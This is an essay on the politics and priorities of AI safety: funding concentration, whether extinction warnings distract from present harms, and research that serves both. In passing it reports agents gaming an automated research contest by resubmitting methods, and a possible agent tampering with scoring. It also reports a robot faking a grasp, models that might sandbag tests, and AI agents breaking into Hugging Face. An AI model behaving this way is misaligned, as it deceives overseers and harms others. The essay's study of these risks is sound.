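In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a small group with unusual moral views was deciding which dangers to humanity mattered, and that the whole field of existential risk, including its work on AI, needed more varied members and funders. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Lazar and Nelson called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which examines the people and institutions around an AI system as well as the system itself. For example, a hospital's diagnostic program may be accurate in tests and still harm patients because nurses have no time to check its answers.

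Concentrated funding makes the concern about membership more serious, because the field depends so heavily on Coefficient Giving that its grantmakers' opinions affect which ideas get tried. People also move between the organisations that fund, do and check the work. METR has hired from Coefficient and other funders, and its founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies whose models it tests. Transformer, which describes these connections, discloses that Coefficient is its own main funder.

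A close community may be too quick to accept evidence for what it already fears. One group of critics compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, to studies of ape language 50 years ago, when researchers read too much into the animals' signs. They noted that most papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who expect superintelligence soon. They take the risk seriously and want more careful experiments.

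Defenders of the field have reasonable replies. Alignment researchers worked almost alone for about a decade, so they naturally know one another. Government agencies had little interest in funding them, so they relied on donors who already worried about AI. People who spoke to Transformer said that members of the field generally handle conflicts of interest in good faith. A moral view can also be correct even if few people hold it, although that doesn't entitle its supporters to make decisions for everyone else.

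Moving the work into mainstream computer science would not make it fully independent either. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited a journal issue on AI and power. They argue that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. Peer review also has problems. The organisers of ICML, a leading conference, have condemned reviewers who hand papers to ChatGPT.

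Paying outsiders to test the field's most important claims might therefore do more good than a general effort to recruit them. A psychologist who studies animal behaviour could look for flaws in an experiment on AI scheming without joining the AI safety community or changing careers. She would need access to the models and data, and her funding should not depend on what she finds.

In politics, a narrow field can limit the bargains that legislators consider. Leicht describes the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by members of Congress Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and strengthened the government centre that tests models. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan.

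Leicht thinks the groups acted as they did because they expected better terms later and because they relied on allies, such as labour unions and child-safety campaigners, who would never have accepted the trade. He finds both reasons defensible, but he fears that no safety group will now support politicians who want to try a different bargain. He admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. The groups could also answer that unity gives them bargaining power, since legislators could offer weak terms if they knew that one safety group would accept them. That answer works only if the groups are right that better terms will come later. If they are wrong, a movement with a single strategy has no alternative.

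### A few people and many agents

AI agents that do research could let a small group try far more ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), two of whom work at Anthropic, tested agents that ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8. They gave the agents ten known failures to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

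For each failure, the agents first surveyed the literature. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score on three to five public tests, and posted the score for the other agents to read.

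The best methods reduced all ten failures, even on a test that the agents had never seen, and largely preserved the models' general abilities. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and came up with 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven.

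An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's day. These figures leave out the cost of the chips and the time of the people who chose the tests and built the system.

The contest was also uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each researcher submitted an idea and couldn't improve it afterward, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which benefited from luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The strongest researchers at AI companies might have done better.

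Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well. On problems with good tests, the agents don't seem to need a specialist with years of experience to tell them what to try. They still depended, though, on the human research they had read at the start.

There were many agents, but most of their methods were alike. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power-seeking, 95 per cent belonged to a single family of techniques. When Chen and colleagues required the methods to be new, the winning method did much better on power-seeking in a separate audit but worse on sycophancy. Many copies of one model are therefore a poor substitute for a large group of people with different training.

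The agents also cheated occasionally. Chen and colleagues caught 39 cases in 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported as successes came from these cases. But they say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and an agent that tried harder might tamper with the scoring itself.

In an early test on a much more capable model, an agent running on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent raised the model's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. The audit did not cover other failures.

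The hardest problems in advanced AI risk have no agreed tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research on these problems could go wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. The agents might argue convincingly that the next, more capable system is safe but make an error that neither people nor other agents notice. Researchers might then confidently release a dangerous system, whereas they would know not to proceed if they had failed to find a solution.

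Automation therefore moves the shortage from people who can find fixes to people who can check them. At $4 an hour, an agent running all year costs about $35,000 in model fees, so ten people with $10 million could run about 285 agents for a year. At the pace of Chen's experiment, those agents would produce over 4,000 methods a day, or more than 400 for each person to check. Good tests can reject most of these methods automatically, but somebody has to design the tests and notice what they miss.

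A small team can direct the search, but a wider range of people would improve the checking. A lawyer or a nurse may recognise a harm that no benchmark covers, and a statistician may see that a result is only luck. Automation also makes the work easier to spread. Chen and colleagues have published their code, and an engineer with little background in safety could use it to fix a known fault in her own product. She would still need access to a capable model and enough chips. Only the AI companies have both at the largest scale, so a small group directing thousands of agents would probably work inside one of them, and outsiders would see only the results the company chose to release.

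## Does concern about superintelligence draw attention from present harms?

Even a small group of specialists affects everyone else if its warnings dominate the public debate about AI. Critics made this objection loudly in 2023, but it is older. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* before ChatGPT's release worried that stories about superintelligence might distract people from more urgent problems. One thought that the vivid storytelling in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books made superintelligence easy to discuss, but that this did not indicate where the greatest risk lay.

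### The critics' case

On 31 March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied to that month's open letter calling for a pause. The four had warned about large language models in a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". In their reply, published on the website of Gebru's research institute (DAIR, 2023), they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify AI-made images. But they thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted readers from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power in a few hands.

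They also worried that someone who imagines a mind behind a chatbot might hold the chatbot responsible for its mistakes and forget the company that built it. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce.

In May 2023 Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter, in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, added AI's use of energy and water to the list of neglected harms. In June *Nature*'s editors argued in their editorial, as quoted by Price, that the spectre of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the arguments for regulation.

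Several AI executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Soon afterward, the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark that people could in theory attend to both extinction risk and present harms, but that money and attention are finite. He knew many of the signers and thought most of them were sincere, but he saw two ways their companies could gain. Worrying about a hypothetical threat costs them much less than fixing biased products or compensating displaced workers. And a product that might end the world sounds very powerful, which makes customers and governments afraid of being left behind.

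Later events support only part of Calo's argument. He expected efforts to prevent extinction to consist of vague papers, workshops and small donations. Coefficient Giving alone has since committed far more than that, but its money comes mainly from a Facebook founder, so AI companies have not had to pay for it.

His advertising theory fits the evidence less well. The newsletter thezvi argues that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction in public, and that some of the most worried employees have resigned to speak. A company that used fear as advertising would presumably encourage such talk. OpenAI also faced a lawsuit, a subpoena from California's attorney general and a federal investigation after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Investors seem not to have minded the warnings, though, since Anthropic went public that November at $1.5 trillion. But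 even if a company profits from a warning, the warning can still be true.

The rest of the argument consists of four claims that evidence can test: that warnings about extinction make the public care less about present harms, and that they push those harms out of the news, legislation and budgets.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

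In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a few lines of text under it. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

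Participants then rated statements about catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Reading about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

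| Rating of present-day harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Whether AI can cause them | 1 to 10 | Not used | +0.14 |
| How likely they are within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| How large their impact would be | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number. Only the rise of 0.18 is still clearly significant after the correction, and it goes against the distraction argument, because reading about extinction made those people think AI more capable of causing ordinary harms too.

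The fall of 0.42 is the only result that favours the distraction argument. After correction, it narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. But half the May participants were British and all the June participants were American, so the June result can't rule out a real effect in Britain.

In the June experiment, people rated present harms as considerably more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the potential impact of both about the same, which is surprising if the catastrophic harms include extinction. Perhaps extinction seemed too unlikely for them to think seriously about its impact.

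The experiments measured attitudes after a single exposure, and a voter who reads about extinction every week for two years might react differently. The ratings also didn't force people to choose between risks, so someone could still rate fraud as a serious problem but want the government to spend its next million pounds on preventing extinction. Nor did the experiments measure what editors, legislators or foundations do. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

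American opinion in autumn 2026 gives a rough idea of the effect of much longer exposure. The pollster David Shor, quoted in thezvi, found that 80 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job loss within five to ten years and 64 per cent thought it could threaten humanity's survival, so at least 44 per cent must have believed both. If fear of extinction had replaced fear of unemployment, the 80 per cent figure should be much lower.

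AI was still only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, roughly level with crime. It had gained as much importance in one week as in the previous year, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the danger. An issue can only move up such a ranking by overtaking others, so worry about AI may be taking attention from issues unrelated to AI.

### News and searches

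The evidence on press coverage is weaker. Hoes and Gilardi cite research by Roe and Perkins on British headlines as a sign that alarming coverage of AI often features extinction. That research doesn't show what newspapers would have printed in place of this coverage.

A proper test would track both the number of stories about each kind of harm and their share of AI coverage over several years. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a month about AI, 40 of them on present harms. A year later it runs 300 a month, 90 of them on present harms. The share on present harms has fallen from 40 to 30 per cent, but the number has more than doubled. A critic of extinction warnings could accurately cite the fall in share, and a defender the rise in number.

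Warnings about extinction became far more prominent in the spring of 2023. Google searches for 11 of 14 topics connected with present harms or military AI were higher in the months after than in the months before. The 14 topics included "algorithmic bias", "copyright" and the names of well-known critics. Searches are an indirect measure of what people notice.

Interest in AI as a whole was also growing, which could explain the rise. After a simple statistical adjustment for this, ten topics show no clear effect in either direction. More searches about extinction were associated with more searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software, and with fewer searches for "copyright" and slightly fewer for "AI ethics".

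These results are weak evidence for either side. The adjustment assumes that nothing else, such as the release of a new model, affected both kinds of search. Most people who search for "copyright" are probably not thinking about AI. Some of the critics gained Twitter followers faster after the warnings began, but that may be because journalists wanted someone to argue against the warnings. A reader who looks up Bender because she dismissed talk of extinction has not necessarily learned anything about biased lending software. The comparison also covers only a few months, so it would miss a slow change in what editors think is news.

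### Laws

The first big American policy after the warnings was President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023. It addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job loss as well as the dangers of very capable models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had said that month that playing up hypothetical dangers shifts money and legislative attention away from existing harms, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which ended both kinds of protection.

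The summit at Bletchley Park a few days after the order fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with catastrophic risks, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were already handling present harms.

Laws passed in 2025 suggest that concern about extinction has not crowded out everything else. California's legislature acted on both catastrophic risks and present harms. One law requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents. Another, which the governor signed about two weeks later, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Congress acted only on a present harm that year, making it a crime to publish sexual images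 of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

A legislature can still trade one kind of protection for the other. The draft Great American AI Act might have benefited people worried about catastrophe at the expense of people whom state AI laws protect. According to Leicht, safety groups rejected the draft partly for the sake of their allies in labour unions and child-safety campaigns. The alliance therefore protected state laws from a deal that safety groups might have accepted on their own.

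Congress's attention shifted sharply towards advanced AI risk in the autumn of 2026. Nate Soares, who had spent years trying to get lawmakers to listen, went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came with questions. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. One enthusiastic viewer, whose account thezvi reprints, thought every senator there wanted new laws and much stricter liability for AI developers. Stricter liability could also help people harmed by existing products, depending on how Congress wrote it. But the hearing took time that the subcommittee could have spent on discrimination, and hearings often shape what legislators do a year or two later. It is too early to tell whether this shift will displace bills on present harms.

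### What Britain's institute dropped

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and removed bias from its remit. This is the clearest example in this dispute of a public body giving up work on a present harm while keeping its work on catastrophe.

When the UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised that the institute would examine risks ranging from social harms like bias and misinformation to the loss of human control (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The science and technology department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023) listed four priorities for testing: dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons, the strength of a system's safeguards, loss of control, and effects on society, including privacy, psychological harm, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

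Fifteen months later, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that the institute would concentrate on security risks. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was deeply concerned.

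But the institute kept working on many present-day harms and added staff for some. It set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and producing child abuse images. The AI Security Institute still lists manipulation and AI's wider effects on society among its subjects, and it funds outside research on emotional dependence on chatbots. The change therefore moved the institute from fairness towards crime and national security, rather than from present harms towards future ones.

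In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) said that his own department was dealing with bias, and named its general work on AI assurance (ways of checking that systems do what their makers claim) and a grant programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That programme ended the following month. It had given just over £465,000 to four projects since 2023, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). The institute's Alignment Project has nearly 60 times as much, though part of that came from OpenAI.

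The fairness projects were useful. In one, Coefficient Systems, a British company unrelated to Coefficient Giving, tested whether language models discriminate between job applicants. For each of four jobs, it wrote eight nearly identical CVs under different names and asked each model to rank them 200 times. The models showed racial and gender bias, and its direction depended on the job. One model favoured women for a post in human resources and men for a post in software engineering. Employers already use similar software, and a public institute could have repeated the test on every new model.

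In July 2026 the UK government broke up Kyle's department. The government's *Machinery of Government changes* gives the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, and online safety and misinformation to the department for culture and media. It does not explicitly assign bias in AI to anyone. Employers who use biased software are still subject to equality law and its regulator, but the department's programme that Kyle offered as the alternative is gone.

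The change is hard to blame on fear of extinction, which was most prominent in British politics in 2023, when the institute took on the subject of bias. By February 2025 ministers mostly talked about growth, and Kyle said the change would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". Fortune (2025) compared his remarks to other calls that week not to be too risk-averse. A government that wanted to sound less cautious had reasons to drop both the word "safety" and the subject of bias.

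But Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If both were right, the institute can't have done much about bias before 2025, despite what its founding paper promised. Its focus would then have narrowed in its first year, when loss of control was a widespread worry and the staff were choosing what to test first. On that reading, the distraction argument explains the early neglect of bias, and the politics of growth explains why the government later made it official.

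### Grants for work on present harms

Some of the best-known organisations that study present harms raised more money after the spring of 2023 than before. They should have found it harder to raise funds if foundations had moved their money towards work on extinction risk. The table compares grants to three of these organisations, spreading each grant evenly over the years it covers. AI for the People is a nonprofit that campaigns against racial bias in technology.

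| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford Foundation to DAIR | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

Both Ford grants date from August 2023, after the warnings had become prominent. The MacArthur grant may have come earlier in the year, in which case it isn't evidence of the warnings' effect. The foundations may also have decided on all three grants before the public mood changed, because large grants take months to approve. The recipients are famous organisations whose founders were often in the news, so their success isn't good evidence of how a small legal clinic fared.

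Still, of the two ten-foundation pledges to address present-day harms described earlier, the one in October 2025 was much larger than the one in November 2023. Donors don't appear to be leaving this cause for advanced AI risk. The foundations may even have given more to balance the money going to advanced AI risk.

Calo mentioned a more direct loss of resources in his 2023 article. Technology companies had laid off many people from their privacy, security and ethics teams, and the stock market had rewarded them for it. Safety work is an obvious target for a company that wants to save money, because it brings in no sales, so fear of extinction is a poor explanation for those cuts. Pressure from shareholders may therefore threaten work on present harms more than warnings about superintelligence do.

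### How much attention does a small chance deserve?

All this evidence concerns whether warnings about extinction take attention from other problems. Price's answer to *Nature*, which he first made with Matthew Connelly in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), is mostly about whether the warnings deserve that attention. His principle is "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be for people to take it seriously. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths.

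Price illustrates the principle with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its 1986 launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the booster seals fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster, but its engineers thought the real chance was about one in 100. Price thinks the editors of *Nature* made a similar mistake, with far more lives at stake, when they dismissed leading AI scientists' warnings as fearmongering without assembling comparable expertise on the other side. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to set such a danger aside, because wrongly ignoring it would do far more harm than wrongly preparing for it.

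One objection to Price's principle is that anyone could demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Price accepts this in general, but replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The principle is a good reply to editors who want people to stop talking about the subject, but a weaker one to Calo, because it doesn't settle how much attention a risk deserves. Calo could accept it and still say that every hour spent on extinction takes time from something else.

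Calo also thought the risk was low, because he saw no obvious path from the models of 2023 to one that could get around every attempt to contain it. That is harder to say after the attack on Hugging Face, although the attack fell well short of defeating every attempt at containment. The attack was also a present-day harm. Much of the attention that advanced AI risk received in 2026 came from this kind of event rather than from thought experiments about the future.

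People disagree about distraction partly because they disagree about the size of the risk. Those who think the chance of extinction is negligible will regard any attention to it as wasted, even if it takes none from other problems, while those who put the chance at one in ten will think it worth diverting some. Evidence about distraction matters most to people between these positions, who think the risk is real but would not want to give up protection against discrimination or fraud in order to work on it.

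### Can one worry strengthen the other?

The February experiment suggests that people who learn of one danger from AI may become more willing to believe in others. In politics, too, concern about one danger can help people working on another. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who often criticises exaggerated claims about AI, said after the experiments appeared that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year before. He thought the AI safety and AI ethics camps had repeatedly benefited from each other since Biden's executive order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

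Work on present harms can also help prevent future ones. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. A regulator that has learned to inspect hiring software, for example, already has staff, legal powers and some experience with companies that don't want to be inspected. Some campaigners want to halt the development of more powerful AI, which would also delay any new ordinary harms from those systems but wouldn't help people whom existing systems have already harmed, such as someone refused a loan by a program.

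Some people who work on advanced AI risk have the opposite fear, that attention to present harms crowds out attention to future ones. Yudkowsky has complained that smaller, current issues derailed the effort to keep AI from killing everyone. Legislators might require companies to fix a visible fault, such as biased answers, and then believe they have dealt with AI safety. The companies could keep building more capable systems as long as they avoided that fault. Researchers and donors might also prefer problems where they can show results within a year.

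Party politics can also lead people worried about superintelligence to neglect present harms. In the United States, many conservatives associate work on bias with censorship, and some people worried about extinction believe this has made politicians hostile to anything called "safety". The British government named bias and freedom of speech together when it removed both from its institute's remit, which suggests that ministers saw the same association. An organisation worried about extinction might therefore gain influence by keeping its distance from campaigns against discrimination, but it would lose the allies who helped defeat the bargain in Congress.

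Nobody has tested this reverse effect as carefully as Hoes and Gilardi tested the original one. But some participants in their experiments read only headlines about present harms, and the data are public, so another researcher could check whether those headlines made people worry less about extinction.

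## How much research serves both present and future safety?

If the same research reduces both present and future harms, focusing on one sacrifices less progress on the other. How much less depends on how much a shared project reduces each kind of harm, compared with a project designed for that kind alone.

Suppose a dollar spent on a specialised project does one unit of good for either present or future safety and none for the other. A shared project that does 0.6 units per dollar for each is better than splitting the money equally between specialised projects, because $100 gives each 60 units instead of 50. One that does 0.9 units for the present and 0.05 for the future is worse than specialised work, because spending $95 on present safety and $5 on future safety would do more for the present and just as much for the future. As long as returns don't diminish, a shared project is worth funding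 if its units per dollar for present and future safety add up to more than one.

Even a good shared project can leave most of the decision about how to divide effort unresolved. A project that is 0.9 times as useful as dedicated work for present safety and 0.2 times as useful for advanced AI risk does better than an 80/20 split, but someone who wanted half the effort to go to advanced AI risk would still want separate work on it. Saying that research helps with both is therefore not very informative without an estimate of how much it helps with each.

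### Near-term and long-term

Researchers have often called the two sides "near-term" and "long-term". Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* against treating the two as disconnected. They said that people who worry about superhuman AI should follow work on privacy and bias, because the policies and research habits that form now could affect what happens later. They also said that people who work on immediate problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans. These are good reasons for each side to read the other's work, but neither side would have to change its budget.

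In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because they combine four separate questions: how capable the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme. For example, software that collects personal data today could change what people expect of privacy for generations, so current capabilities can have long-term effects. They worried that researchers were neglecting such cases, along with effects five to ten years away, because neither label fits them.

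The labels also caused misunderstandings. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with survey evidence that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and could achieve anything yet.

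Dropping the labels would not end the disagreement, though. The most extreme possibilities are usually among the least certain, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest this tension may be a central cause of the divide. A funder who insists on well-understood problems will still choose different projects from one who insists on the largest possible stakes.

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a new division between people who want AI to benefit society, whether now or later, and people who develop it for its intellectual interest. He thought the first group could cooperate on professional norms, policy and some technical research. For example, an engineer who learns to care about the safety of medical software may still care about it when the software becomes far more capable. His example of technical research was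 a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others on how to stop AI systems from causing unintended harm, which Amodei considered relevant to both present and future AI.

Baum's plan would bring more people into safety research without taking anyone from either side. It leaves open how to divide them between the two, and it barely addresses people who build AI mainly for profit, who matter more now than they did in 2018. On policy, at least, the two sides can work together without first agreeing on priorities. *Bridging the gap* recommends an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons.

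### From ordinary harms to catastrophe

The overlap would be larger if present-day harms made an existential catastrophe more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) describe several ways this could happen in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. By "risk factor" they mean something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or weakens our response to one, even if it would not be one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example.

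One of their causal chains begins with social media. Algorithms that try to keep people on a site favour posts that make them angry, including false ones. Some readers then stop trusting governments and health agencies. When a dangerous virus appears, perhaps an engineered one, fewer people accept vaccines or quarantine, so the virus spreads further. Another chain begins with countries competing over AI. Competition raises the risk of war between nuclear powers and gives developers a reason to skip safety checks. If developers are still skipping those checks when they build human-level AI, they could end up with a system that nobody controls.

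Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen did not estimate how much risk each chain adds, and they mostly set aside AI's benefits, such as help in responding to the same dangers. Their map is a reason to investigate these connections, but funders can't use it to decide how much to spend on them.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The usual "decisive" hypothesis is that one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes extinction or permanent decline.

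She illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which fake images and false stories have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Surveillance has destroyed people's trust in their institutions, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to handle.

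The last step, from severe damage to permanent collapse, is the hardest to defend. Countries have rebuilt after world wars and epidemics, and people often respond to growing harm by passing laws or changing their behaviour. Kasirzadeh doesn't try to identify the point of no return. Her scenario makes an accumulative catastrophe conceivable without showing that it is likely.

If Kasirzadeh is right, even someone who cares only about extinction should fund some work on present-day harms. But that person would prioritise different harms from someone who cares about today's victims. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm threatens civilisation. Misinformation in an epidemic might, whereas biased hiring software can ruin careers without doing much to endanger a power grid. People who work on discrimination could reasonably object to having their work valued only for its contribution to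 human survival. And if the catastrophe is decisive, even a healthier society may have no way to control a superintelligence.

### Interpretability

Technical research overlaps more directly, because engineers may be able to use the same method on present and future systems. Suppose a bank wants to use interpretability research to find out whether its lending model discriminates. Researchers give the model many applications and record the numbers it computes before each decision. They look for a pattern in those numbers that correlates with an applicant's race, or with a proxy such as postcode. Then they alter the pattern and see whether the decision changes. If it does, they have found a cause that the bank can try to remove.

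Researchers can look for dishonesty in the same way. They collect statements they know to be true or false, find a pattern that separates the model's honest answers from its lies, and use it to warn people when the model may be lying.

Both searches start with a concept that people already have and examples they can label. Researchers may be unable to tell which statements are false when a system knows much more than they do. The system may also use concepts that nobody has named. If a search finds no deception, researchers might have looked for the wrong pattern.

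This matters more for advanced AI risk because, as *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out, safety research needs evidence that a system won't do something, even when people push it to. Most AI research only has to show that a system can do something. The bank gains from finding one cause of discrimination even if others remain, but one hidden cause of deception in a superintelligence could be enough for disaster.

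### Training from human feedback

In the second method, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A separate model learns to predict their choices, and the main model then learns to give answers that the separate model scores highly. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Companies also use the method to teach models to refuse requests for help with crimes.

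Today's users gain a great deal from this training. *Position* (2026), a paper about the misuse of such methods, cites reports of suicides that it attributes to badly aligned chatbots. It argues that alignment will matter even more as systems act with less supervision.

However, the method rewards whatever the judges like, and the judges can be wrong. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, the hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Someone watching from another angle would have noticed. If a superhuman system wrote a million lines of code, people might have no way to see what was wrong with it.

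Repairs may also wear off. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced sycophancy and deception in small models, but the researchers did not test whether the improvements would last through a long period of further training on other tasks.

Better control over a model's behaviour can even make the model easier to misuse. A government could use the same training to make a chatbot refuse to discuss the government's crimes. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that some methods for preventing an AI takeover could make catastrophic misuse by people more likely. It leaves the size of this effect as an open empirical question, and proposes looking for methods that prevent takeover without giving anyone such fine control.

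### Tests for dangerous abilities

A test for a dangerous ability starts with a specific threat, such as a model that can find security holes in hospital software. Experts write tasks and decide what level of success would call for stronger safeguards. Testers then try to get the model to perform its best, sometimes after removing its tendency to refuse. If the model reaches that level, the company can restrict access or delay the release. Such testing protects hospitals now and gives people early warning of what later models may be able to do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes it as a way to track how capable systems are and whether existing safety methods can still handle them.

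A test only measures the danger, and someone still has to act on the result. It also covers only the abilities that experts think to test and know how to score. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. Many tests are too simple even for current systems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) covers about 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), 68 per cent of which consisted of single exchanges. Those can't show what an agent would do over several days.

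Interpretability, human feedback and testing all depend on a person who can recognise a lie, a bad answer or a dangerous result. If each independently had a 10 per cent chance of failing, all three would fail together only one time in a thousand. But if they all fail once systems become too capable for people to judge, using three methods is no safer than one. For this reason, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares safety techniques by how they fail.

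### Work that helps mainly one side

Some useful research on present harms does almost nothing to help control a superintelligence. Examples include showing rejected borrowers how to get a different decision, helping victims of fake sexual images, and finding out which training helps displaced workers get new jobs.

Other research, such as MIRI's theoretical work on how agents reason, may serve only future safety. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists similar questions, including how to model an advanced system that plans only a short way ahead or doesn't act as an agent. The answers might matter enormously one day, but they wouldn't help a patient or a borrower now.

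A funder who supported only shared projects, perhaps as a fair compromise, would neglect both groups. This policy would drop the work least likely to find support on the other side.

### When "safety" means capability

Companies have a commercial reason to like research that improves today's products. They can't let an AI system run part of a business unless they can control it, so making it controllable also makes it more useful. *From AGI to ASI* similarly calls alignment a possible bottleneck for capability. But a company could label ordinary product development as safety research, and a funder could then count the same money towards both present and future safety even though it bought little of either.

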